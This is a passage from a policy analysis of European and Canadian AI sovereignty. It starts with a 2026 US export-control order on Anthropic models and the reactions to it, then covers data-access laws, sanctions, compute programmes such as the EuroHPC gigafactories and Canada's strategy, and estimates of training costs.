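The Commerce Department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). These were more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026), and Anthropic describes them as US organisations. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Cyber Security News, 2026). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

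| | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, all users | Off | Off | On |
| Mythos 5, approved US organisations | Off | Allowed | On |
| Mythos 5, foreign partners | Off | Off | Subject to talks between Anthropic and the US government |
| Other Claude models | On | On | On |

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the US government (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). It also promised US agencies expanded early access to new models that matter to national security and to their safeguards, so that the agencies could test both before release.

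When Fable 5 became available again, it had a new classifier that Anthropic had worked on with the government. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. So a programmer in Lyon or Montreal got back a slightly more restrictive model, on terms that a foreign government had helped set. The change may well have been sensible, but a customer that held the model's weights could have decided for itself whether to adopt it.

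The US government kept its influence over who gets Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners, domestic and international.

### What European and Canadian officials did next

In response, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 14 June that the Commission was examining the practical consequences for European users, and that measures of this kind "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026)). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for tech sovereignty, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and urged the swift adoption of measures to reduce its dependence on foreign technology (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security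 risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026)).

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, made a similar argument without blaming Washington. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said, but Canada would be doing something wrong if it did not "build out and diversify" (Gillies (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*). Carney, who ran Canada's central bank during the 2008 financial crisis, compared reliance on a few AI models to the systemic risks of that year (Stan (2026), in *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). The comparison is good in one respect, because if thousands of organisations depend on the same model and it is withdrawn, they all lose it at once and need a substitute at the same time.

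In France, politicians from Jordan Bardella on the far right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left treated the order as proof of dependence, and Bardella urged support for Mistral. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, which sells an alternative to US models, called the order a "massive wake-up call" (Rieger (2026), in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*).

The push for sovereign AI began before these reactions. Canada had published its national strategy, and the Commission had proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act, several days before the order. The Act would not have helped most of the Europeans who lost Fable 5, since its levels apply to cloud services that public bodies buy. The order probably made Canada's investment in Cohere four months later easier to defend politically, but the strategy had already called for such stakes.

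### Whether it was a kill switch

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, called the order a clear case of a "kill switch". The law professor Théodore Christakis disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*. According to reporting available in June, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, including Americans. Christakis argues that they then turned to export controls because no other law gave them a clear and immediate way to stop the models.

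On this reading, the order singled out foreigners because export control works by nationality, not because the government wanted to hurt them. The argument depends on whether other legal tools would have worked. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions, requires the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, not for recalling a product. No US regulator can recall AI software as the Food and Drug Administration can act against a drug. Export control was available the same day.

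Christakis still criticises the order because it denied the model to a French engineer defending a hospital but did not apply to an American criminal. The process involved no consultation with allies and reportedly came down to a ninety-minute ultimatum.

The case against a deliberate attack on Europe is persuasive, but buyers also have to worry about accidental harm. A hospital that suddenly loses its model faces the same immediate problem whether or not anyone intended it. Intent matters more for how long a cut-off lasts. Anthropic had to disconnect its American customers as well, so both the company and those customers had strong reason to want a quick settlement, which gave foreign users some unplanned protection.

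That protection was already weaker by 26 June, when American organisations got Mythos 5 back and foreign ones did not. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals, in case other models face similar controls. The protection could weaken further if suppliers and their customers become good at identifying foreign users, because a future order could then cut off only foreigners, and fewer people in Washington would press to end it.

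The harm in June was also limited because Anthropic's other models kept working. A lawyer who used Fable 5 to summarise contracts could switch to Opus 4.8 with some loss of quality. For this kind of work, a country needs a reliable substitute, which need not be a frontier model. In network defence, however, an attacker with a stronger model may find flaws that a defender with a weaker one misses, so a reliable domestic model would only partly replace Mythos 5.

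### American legal orders for data

An American supplier may also have to give a customer's data to the US authorities. The main law is the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act of 2018 (CLOUD Act). It grew out of a dispute in which Microsoft argued that a US warrant did not cover emails it stored in Dublin. Congress settled the matter by requiring providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they keep it.

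Under the Act, American officials still need a warrant or another legal order to obtain foreign data, and a provider can challenge that order. The Act itself offers one ground for a challenge, which applies when the customer is not American and disclosure would break the law of a country that has a special agreement with the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements. Without one, a provider in the EU may face conflicting duties, because European data-protection law does not recognise a foreign court's demand for personal data unless a treaty supports it.

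In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US authorities without French consent. He could not, but added that it had never happened. The US authorities certainly have the legal power to demand such data, but there is little evidence that they have used it against European public bodies. Hogg's *Anthropic’s AI shutdown and the risk to Canada’s data centres* (2026) applies the point to Canadian provinces spending money to attract hyperscalers. A data centre in Canada with an American operator is still subject to American law.

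Customers can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the keys, so that the provider can hand over only unreadable data. This is harder with an AI model, which normally has to process requests unencrypted. Some chips can shield text from the operator during processing, but the customer must then trust the chip maker. Suppliers may also keep the text afterwards. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and a legal order could cover the data during that time.

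A ministry could keep American companies from holding its requests by running an open-weight model on machines whose operator is outside US jurisdiction. The model would not have to be at the frontier, and it could even be American.

### Sanctions and the International Criminal Court

US sanctions can bar American companies from serving a person or organisation. In February 2025, President Trump signed an order authorising sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. Karim Khan, the court's British chief prosecutor, was the first official listed. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

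Many European politicians said that Microsoft had cut off the court. Microsoft denied this, saying that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. The court kept its service, but that official, Khan, lost his account. Microsoft's statement leaves open whether the company or the court's own staff disconnected him, but either would have been acting because of American sanctions.

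The sanctions were later extended to citizens of countries now building sovereign AI. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned four more court officials, including the judges Kimberly Prost of Canada and Nicolas Guillou of France. Guillou told *Le Monde* that American companies, including Amazon and PayPal, had closed his accounts. That autumn the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a German state-owned company.

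Khan's loss of email under the sanctions is a better example of targeted foreign power than the June order, because no American customer shared the loss and the sanctions had no end date. It is also more relevant to the everyday work of governments. A court, ministry or hospital in the same position would need dependable software for messages and documents, perhaps with a competent model attached, but it would not need the world's best model.

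### Revenue and skilled jobs

The economic argument is that a country without its own AI developers has to keep paying foreign ones. Asterès, a French consultancy, estimated in 2025 that European organisations spent about €265 billion a year on American cloud services and business software, around 80 percent of their spending on such products. The study was for Cigref, an association of large French companies that buy these services, and most of the money was not for AI. The estimate still indicates how much revenue could go to foreign AI developers if models take over more of what business software does.

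Investors expect the developers of frontier models to earn a great deal of money. A funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion by June 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), about forty times Mistral's valuation three months later.

But a country also benefits from using AI, and it can lose more from using a worse domestic model than it gains from owning it. Suppose a model costs €30 per employee per month and an hour of an employee's time costs €40. If a foreign model saves one more hour a month than the domestic one, the economy loses €40 of work for each employee who uses the domestic model, in order to keep €30 in revenue. Some of that €30 also goes abroad, because the domestic developer has to buy foreign chips.

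Skilled jobs are a stronger part of the argument, since engineers who learn to train large models can later found companies or teach others. Foreign companies can also provide this training. Mistral's founders came from the Paris laboratories of Google DeepMind and Meta, and Gomez worked at Google before co-founding Cohere. But a domestic developer gives such people a reason to stay, which matters to Canada because so many of its start-ups end up with headquarters abroad.

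To win private customers who are free to choose their supplier, a developer needs a model that is near the frontier or clearly better at something, such as running on a customer's own machines. A reliable model may be enough to win public contracts, because the government can decide to pay more for a domestic supplier. That revenue comes from taxpayers, so it is closer to a subsidy than to an export.

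### Performance in national languages

Models learn mostly from English text, and governments worry that the models work badly in other languages. OpenAI tested this in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which it machine-translated into 26 languages. GPT-4 answered 85.5 percent of questions correctly in English, 83.7 percent in German, 80.9 percent in Latvian and 76.5 percent in Icelandic. In Telugu, a language with more than 80 million native speakers in India, it got 62 percent.

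The performance gap between English and other large European languages was therefore small even in 2023, and it has not grown. According to Anthropic's documentation, its 2025 models' scores in French, German, Italian and Spanish are 97 to 98 percent of their English scores. On this measure, France and Germany have little reason to build a model for the sake of their languages.

The language argument is stronger for smaller languages, though it doesn't necessarily justify a national model. GPT-4 scored higher in Icelandic than the 70.1 percent its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in English. A domestic model a generation behind could therefore be worse than a foreign frontier model even in the national language. Iceland chose to work with OpenAI instead of building its own model, and Icelandic volunteers helped train GPT-4 to write better Icelandic.

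Exam scores do not fully measure how well a model meets local needs. A translated question about American history does not test whether a model knows Quebec's civil law or writes a letter that a Belgian pensioner would find polite. *Global MMLU* (Singh et al., 2024), a study led by Cohere's research arm, found that 28 percent of the questions in the MMLU exam required culturally sensitive knowledge. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 85 percent were about North America or Europe.

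Cost is also a factor, because developers usually charge by the token and their software may split the same sentence into more tokens in one language than in another. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, found differences of up to fifteen times, though the main European languages were not the worst cases.

A government can deal with most of these problems by fine-tuning an open-weight model on local text, or by supplying that text to any developer willing to use it. Both approaches require good data and people who know the language. A strong underlying model helps, but the government does not need to have built it.

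### Military and intelligence use

Armed forces have to consider how a supplier will let them use its models, as well as whether it will keep supplying them. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over permitted uses in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted contracts that let it use AI models "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic asked for exemptions covering autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, after the company refused the Pentagon's terms, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models, as Kahn recounts. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models in government work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

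The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that a supplier's terms may rule out uses that a government's own law permits. A ministry in Paris or Ottawa has less power to change those terms than the Pentagon did. But Anthropic is an American company, so a domestic supplier can also refuse its own government. The Pentagon could turn to several other American developers, while Canada has only one large developer of general models, Cohere. If Cohere refused a contract, the Canadian government would have no domestic alternative of similar size.

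Licences for open-weight models can restrict military use too. Meta's standard licence terms for Llama prohibited it. In November 2024 the company made an exception for US national security agencies and those of a few close allies, including Canada. It did not extend the exception to France and Germany until September 2025. Meta could not have stopped the German army from running a copy of the weights before then, but a ministry that complied with the licence would have had to wait. The Mistral 3 family is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict military use.

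France has gone furthest in buying a domestic model for defence. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the forces and associated public bodies access to Mistral's models, run on French-controlled infrastructure. Mistral has also worked since early 2025 with Helsing, a German maker of military AI and drones. In Canada, by contrast, the best-known security use of AI in 2026 was the cyber agency's access to an American model.

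Intelligence agencies have a further reason to avoid a foreign service, because their questions are secret. An analyst who asks a supplier's model to translate intercepted messages reveals what the agency has intercepted to anyone who can read the supplier's records. So the agency needs a model that runs on its own isolated machines.

Translation, logistics and sorting documents require a reliable model, but not a frontier one. Cyber operations are the main exception, because one side's model competes directly with another's. The defence case therefore rests mostly on holding the weights and being free to use them. A smaller but important part of it requires a frontier model, which neither Canada nor any European country can now supply for itself.

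### Bargaining power

A buyer with an alternative can refuse a bad offer. Let *V*f be what a foreign model is worth to a government, *V*d what a domestic one is worth, and *P*d the price of the domestic model. The most the government should pay for the foreign model is then

*P*d + (*V*f − *V*d)

A domestic model saves money even for a government that never buys it, but only if it is good enough for officials to switch to. In an invented example, a foreign model is worth €100 per employee per month, and a domestic one is worth €80 and costs €20. The foreign supplier can charge at most €40, because above that price the domestic model would be the better deal. If there were no alternative, the supplier could charge up to €100. If the domestic model were worth only €30, the limit would be €90.

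A foreign open-weight model running on the government's own machines limits the price in the same way a domestic model would, and the government pays nothing to develop it. Having a domestic developer also protects the government in case foreign developers stop publishing their best weights.

Bargaining with a foreign government is harder. European officials objected to the June order, but the known terms of its withdrawal were commitments Anthropic made to Washington. According to The Next Web, several outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear that foreign rivals would catch up. Even if that fear played a part, those rivals were probably Chinese, because no European or Canadian model was close enough to the frontier to give Washington much reason for concern.

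Countries can also gain access through expertise. Britain has no frontier developer comparable to Anthropic, yet its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch because its testers are useful to the company. That gave Britain early access to the model but no right to keep that access, since the order also covered foreign testers. Rieger notes that after the order, some Canadian commentators argued that middle powers need guaranteed access to foreign frontier models. A country that wants such a guarantee will need to offer something in return, and a merely reliable domestic model may not be enough.

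## Computing capacity and what it costs

Any domestic model needs chips, and European and Canadian governments have begun to pay for some of them. The EU does this mainly through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a Luxembourg-based body that funds shared supercomputers with money from the EU, 37 participating states and three private members. Canada has its own C$2 billion strategy. Most of this money reaches users slowly because somebody has to find a site, order the machines and decide who may use them.

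### From a budget to a chip-hour

A computer in Stuttgart illustrates the steps. In December 2024 EuroHPC chose HammerHAI, a group of German research centres, to run an AI Factory, its name for a public supercomputer with staff who help companies and researchers use it. The group's leader, the High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart, already ran supercomputers, so it did not have to develop an empty site or request a grid connection. EuroHPC invited bids from computer makers in April 2025 and signed a contract with the American company HPE in March 2026, 15 months after choosing HammerHAI, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). HPE was to deliver the machine by the end of June and have it running in the second half of the year. The whole process was meant to take about two years.

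The €55 million budget covers purchase, delivery, installation and maintenance. EuroHPC pays half, and the German federal government and the state of Baden-Württemberg pay the rest. Most of the computing power comes from Nvidia chips, though one part uses chips from the Dutch company Axelera AI. If each chip costs roughly €50,000, including its share of the servers and network, €55 million would buy about 1,100, a little over a third of the number Mistral used to train Mistral Large 3.

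EuroHPC and the German side each allocate computing time in proportion to what they paid, and eligible European users get it free. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of slides, lists the ways to apply across the network. Companies choose between a "playground" for first trials, a "fast lane" and a large-scale track. Researchers with an AI project get a fixed allocation for 12 months, after a review that takes about a month. The review takes six months for the largest scientific projects. Commercial cloud providers can be much quicker, but they charge for every hour.

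### The AI Factories

EuroHPC has selected 19 AI Factories in 16 countries. The first seven, in Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Spain and Sweden, represented a €1.5 billion investment and were due by the end of 2026, according to Data Center Dynamics' *EuroHPC JU names seven AI factory hosting sites*. Six more followed in March 2025, in Austria, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Poland and Slovenia (AIwire, *EuroHPC JU Selects Additional AI Factories to Strengthen Europe’s AI Leadership*, 2025). EuroHPC JU (2025) announced the last six that October, in Czechia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain. Another 13 sites, called antennas, give users elsewhere remote access to the factories' machines.

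The factories and antennas have mobilised €2.6 billion. EuroHPC puts total investment in its supercomputers and AI Factories at about €10 billion for 2021 to 2027, which means much of that money is for general scientific computing. EuroHPC plans 15 new supercomputers designed for AI and one major upgrade, and expects them to increase AI computing capacity fivefold.

JUPITER, in Jülich, is the most powerful machine in the network, with the equivalent of about 24,000 H100 chips. It ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The ranking makes Europe look stronger in AI than it is, because it measures high-precision arithmetic, which scientists need and AI developers mostly don't, and because companies seldom enter their AI clusters. France's Alice Recoque, the next European machine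 of JUPITER's class, is due in 2027.

### The planned gigafactories

A gigafactory is supposed to have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as JUPITER. On 30 July 2026, EuroHPC invited consortia to bid for up to seven gigafactories in two size classes, called "lots". The table gives the minimum requirements in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). Chip numbers are in H100-equivalents, so a site with newer chips would need fewer.

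| | Lot 1: up to four sites | Lot 2: up to three sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips in phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Power for computing in phase 2 | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| EU money per site in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per site in phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Money from participating states | At least as much as the EU | At least as much as the EU |

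EuroHPC estimates that each site will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) gives the intended split for the whole programme as about €10 billion from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors. The member states must at least match the EU's contribution. If they match it exactly, the EU and the member states would each pay about a sixth of the total, and companies about two-thirds.

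The EU and the states promise to buy computing time over five years, and they start paying only when a site is running. The consortium has to raise the construction money first, though it can show its lenders a guaranteed customer. The arrangement protects taxpayers if a site never opens, but a consortium without rich backers may be unable to start.

The tender also caps the EU's contribution at 17 percent of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. To draw the full €1 billion, a Lot 2 site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment alone, more than EuroHPC's basic estimate for an entire gigafactory. If a site cost €4.5 billion, including €3.5 billion for equipment, the EU could contribute at most €595 million, so it would reach the headline total only if sites cost well above the minimum.

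Only the first phase has firm EU funding, up to €1 billion for all seven sites. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which the member states and the European Parliament have not yet agreed on. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026) makes fairly clear that most of the public funding is still only planned.

In phase 1 of a Lot 2 site, the EU and the states together spend €400 million over five years. At €2 per hour for one H100-equivalent, that would buy the public 200 million chip-hours, or full-time use of about 4,600 chips. This is 11 percent of a 40,000-chip site, and the operator has to sell the rest. The public share may be smaller, because the authorities are buying managed services, including ready-made models for public bodies and small companies, which cost more than bare chips.

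### Missed dates

In slides from March 2026, EuroHPC promised the gigafactory call for that spring, but it came at the end of July, with a deadline of 12 November. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Large consortia usually file at the last moment, so the absence of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence that they lacked interest. But the later extensions suggest that neither the bidders nor the governments were ready.

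On 5 November EuroHPC moved the Lot 1 deadline again, to 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures and submit financial commitments (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). Bidders in either lot who had already filed a bid or a draft had to resubmit it through a new link. According to unnamed sources in a Europa Press story, the Commission also moved the Lot 2 deadline at the end of the month, to 30 December, to give bidders more time to prepare (El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026)). Spain is competing in Lot 2 with a consortium that includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing.

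The target for opening the sites was mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Winners have up to 18 months from signing the contract to get their first chips running. If the Commission makes its awards early in 2027, Lot 2 sites could still meet the target, but Lot 1 sites that use the full 18 months will probably miss it.

A new grid connection takes longer than eighteen months in much of Europe, so a bidder effectively needs a site that already has power. Portugal has proposed Sines, a port south of Lisbon with electricity and submarine data cables. The country has offered up to €200 million to buy computing time there, which EuroHPC would match, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). Markus Kemper of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said German investors were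 watching the project but worried about bureaucracy.

### American customers in European gigafactories

The tender requires a company under EU control to lead each gigafactory project and qualified staff to operate the critical systems from inside the EU. Each consortium should also have a European-controlled software stack working within four years of the gigafactory's opening. Proposing European chips for phase 2 is optional.

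The rules for customers are looser. American hyperscalers can be "anchor customers", large buyers whose contracts help finance the site, and can keep control of the capacity they rent. The services they sell using that capacity may be exempt from the tender's sovereignty conditions. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the companies with enough demand to make such sites profitable are likely to be the ones whose dominance Europe wants to reduce.

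Some safeguards apply. The operator must screen users across the whole site, including a hyperscaler's customers, and a public board must approve any access agreement with a foreign entity that raises security concerns. Bidders also need a plan to find more European customers over time. Because a European company controls the building and the machines, it could rent the capacity to someone else once the American company's contract expired. Until then, a ministry that bought a hyperscaler's AI service there would have little more sovereignty than in the hyperscaler's own data centre.

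### Canada's compute strategy

Canada launched its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in December 2024, with C$2 billion over five years. Department of Finance Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024) divides the money into up to C$700 million to attract private investment in data centres, up to C$1 billion for public computing infrastructure and up to C$300 million to help Canadian companies buy computing time. The public infrastructure money includes up to C$705 million for a Canadian-owned supercomputer and up to C$200 million for improving existing public machines in the meantime (Government of Canada, 2025). The remaining amount, about C$95 million, is presumably for the smaller secure system that Shared Services Canada and the National Research Council will lead, partly for national security work.

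The first award went to Cohere, which received up to C$240 million from Ottawa, about a third of the cost of a C$725 million project to buy computing time in Canada. *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere’s $725M Canadian AI compute plan* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that Cohere chose a new site built by CoreWeave, a New Jersey cloud company, and that other companies would also be able to rent chips there. Cohere does not own the data centre, which was due to open in 2025. C$725 million was about US$500 million at the time. At US$2 per chip-hour, that would pay for roughly 7,000 chips for four years, though neither Cohere nor the government has given the length of the contract.

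Before the award, Cohere trained its models on American infrastructure because it could not get enough computing power in Canada. A senior official told Hemmadi that the government wanted to keep the company grounded in the Canadian market. The official also called Cohere the only Canadian AI company large enough to justify a new data centre on its own.

Some Canadian data-centre operators objected that the money would help an American rival. Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst answered that the company had picked CoreWeave through a competitive process, and the official said the choice was Cohere's. The chips come from Nvidia, also a Cohere investor, according to BetaKit's *Cohere secures federal backing to build multibillion-dollar Canadian AI data centre*.

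On the five tests of sovereignty, the project passes for location and fails for law and ownership. The critics had a good case, because this was the first award under a strategy with "sovereign" in its name. The loss of sovereignty is limited, since Cohere holds the weights of its models and could move them to another operator with spare chips. The official expected the deal to be a one-off, with later awards going mostly to Canadian suppliers of computing power.

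### Shares of the world's AI compute

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in their sample of large AI clusters, and China about 15 percent. These shares are approximate because the sample covered only a minority of the world's AI chips. The paper assigns clusters to countries by location rather than ownership.

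The gigafactory plans give a rough upper limit on the EU's AI compute. Stan reports that seven sites with at least 100,000 chips each would more than double it. If so, the EU had fewer than 700,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2026, less than 5 percent of the 15 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide in January. JUPITER accounts for about 0.16 percent of that worldwide total, and the chips that Cohere's project might pay for would equal about 0.05 percent.

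The first phase of all seven gigafactories would add at least 220,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5 percent of the world's January total. But the sites will not open before 2028. Even if the world's stock only doubles each year, it will reach about 85 million by mid-2028, and the new sites will hold about 0.25 percent of it.

### The cost of one training run

The computing cost of training a model depends on four numbers:

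Cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. An H100 can theoretically perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation it performs 4 × 10^14 per second, so a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million.

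These inputs are now too low for a frontier model. Epoch AI estimated that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, and the best models of late 2026 have probably used more. Developers also have faster chips, such as Nvidia's B200, which performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at the same precision. The table uses an assumed rental price of $4 an hour for the B200 because the price varies with the supplier and contract length.

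| | Basic example | Run on the scale of Grok 4 | Model the size of Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Chip speed per second | 10^15 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Price per chip-hour | $2 | $4 | $2 |
| Chip-hours | 69 million | 154 million | 3.5 million |
| Cost | $140 million | $620 million | $7 million |

The last column uses the 6*N* rule, with *N* = 41 billion and an assumed 20 trillion tokens of text. Mistral's 3,000 chips would finish a training run of this size in about seven weeks. The run would cost about one-ninetieth as much as the frontier run.

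At these prices, the newer chip is much faster but cuts the cost per operation by only about 11 percent, because it is also almost proportionally more expensive to rent. Training in less precise arithmetic saves more because it can roughly double a chip's speed, which would reduce the cost of the frontier run to about $310 million.

By the same arithmetic, JUPITER, one of Europe's public machines, could finish the basic run in about four months if nobody else used it, but the larger one would take 20 months. A full-sized Lot 2 gigafactory would need about five months for the larger run. However, the public's own hours at a Lot 2 site in phase 1 come to only about 40 million a year, so even the basic run would take 21 months with those hours alone. The tender asks operators to provide computing time in a single block for very heavy jobs, but only on a "best-efforts basis".

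### What the formula leaves out

The final training run is a small part of a frontier developer's spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including around $5 billion on research and development. Most of that research compute went to experiments and other work rather than the final training runs of released models. A developer has to try many designs at small scale before risking hundreds of millions of dollars on one, and some large runs still fail.

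Staff are the next big cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that pay for researchers and engineers, including shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Data can be expensive too. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

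If a European developer pays $620 million for a final run, spends three times as much on experiments and failed runs, and employs 500 people at $1 million each, the model costs about $3 billion before the developer licenses any data or serves any users. That is most of the €3 billion that Mistral raised in September 2026, and more than the EU and the states together plan to spend on the first phase of all seven gigafactories.

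Serving users costs extra, and a successful model can easily use more chips this way than it did in training.

### The premium for sovereign hosting

There seems to be no reliable public measurement of how much more it costs to run AI on a fully sovereign service than on an ordinary one. The closest figure is the extra charge for controlling location alone. According to Anthropic's documentation, Amazon's and Google's clouds charge 10 percent more for Claude models from the 4.5 generation onward if a customer requires requests to stay in one region.

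Canada's fund for smaller companies repays up to two-thirds of a company's bill for Canadian computing time but only up to half of its bill for foreign computing time. At the maximum rates, the company pays a third of the Canadian bill or half of the foreign one, so the Canadian supplier is cheaper for it if its price is less than 50 percent higher. These rates indicate that the government will tolerate a premium of up to 50 percent, but not that Canadian computing time actually costs that much more.

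The gigafactory tender could produce better evidence. Every bidder must quote an hourly price for each type of chip and level of service, and EuroHPC will adjust the prices for performance to make them comparable. If it published the results, anyone could compare them with commercial rates. A premium may matter less than it appears for a service that costs $10 million a year, since an extra 20 percent is $2 million, which a large government can afford. On a $3 billion model programme, a 20 percent premium on the computing bill would be about $500 million.

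### Public budgets and American spending

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together, that is up to about $740 billion.

At that rate, the four companies spend the €1 billion that the EU has firmly committed to gigafactories in a little over half a day. The full €10 billion of public money, which will take years to arrive, would cover about six days of their spending, and the €30 billion that includes private investment would cover about 17. Canada's C$2 billion over five years would cover less than one day.

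The comparison is slightly unfair, because the American totals include warehouses, offices and computers for ordinary cloud services. The companies also spend part of the money in Europe and Canada, where local customers can rent the chips. But even if only half of the $740 billion went to AI, a modest increase in public funding would fall far short of closing the gap.

### Second place and Nvidia

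Critics of these programmes can argue that Europe and Canada will remain permanently behind the leaders and that the money will still go to Nvidia. Much of the evidence supports them. A region with a few percent of the world's AI chips cannot outspend the leaders on experiments, and the leaders will have advanced further by the time the gigafactories open. Nvidia supplies the main chips for both HammerHAI and Cohere's data centre.

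After a trade deal with Washington, the Commission signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give gigafactory consortia "seamless access" to hardware, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). Such letters are useful in a shortage but would not help against export controls.

Defenders of sovereign AI reply that most public work needs only a reliable model, which a developer behind the leaders can supply. A ministry could use a model that cost $7 million to train, or several times that including experiments and staff. Defenders accept Nvidia's profit as the price of a system that no foreign company can switch off.

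Running a model takes far less computing power than training a leading one. If each employee in a civil service of 350,000, about the size of Canada's, had a model read or write 50,000 tokens a day, a model that uses 41 billion weights at a time would need about 1.4 × 10^21 operations a day. Chips are less efficient at this work than at training, but assuming 10 percent utilisation, about 500 H100s could do it all within an eight-hour day. Renting them all year at $2 an hour each would cost about $9 million.

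That estimate depends heavily on how people use AI. An agent that works on a task for hours can process millions of tokens. If every employee used 5 million tokens a day, the same civil service would need 50,000 chips, more than a Lot 2 gigafactory must have in its first phase. Governments that expect to rely on agents therefore have a reason to build large sites even if they never train a frontier model.

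The defenders' replies are convincing for today's office work, but they support the AI Factories better than the gigafactories. If 500 chips can serve a national administration, the existing network is large enough for many public services. Gigafactories make sense if agents become common in government, or if European companies want to train very large models and can pay for them. Open Future makes the related point that the EU is betting on future demand for this kind and scale of infrastructure. If that demand comes late, the operators will have to fill their sites with other customers, most likely American ones.

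## Models built in Europe and Canada

A country's developers can train their own AI model from scratch, continue training somebody else's open-weight model, or build a small model for a single task such as translation. Training from scratch costs the most and leaves the fewest dependencies. Cohere and Mistral are among the few prominent companies that build large models outside the United States and China, according to Nolan's *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (2026).

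### Training from scratch: Mistral Large 4

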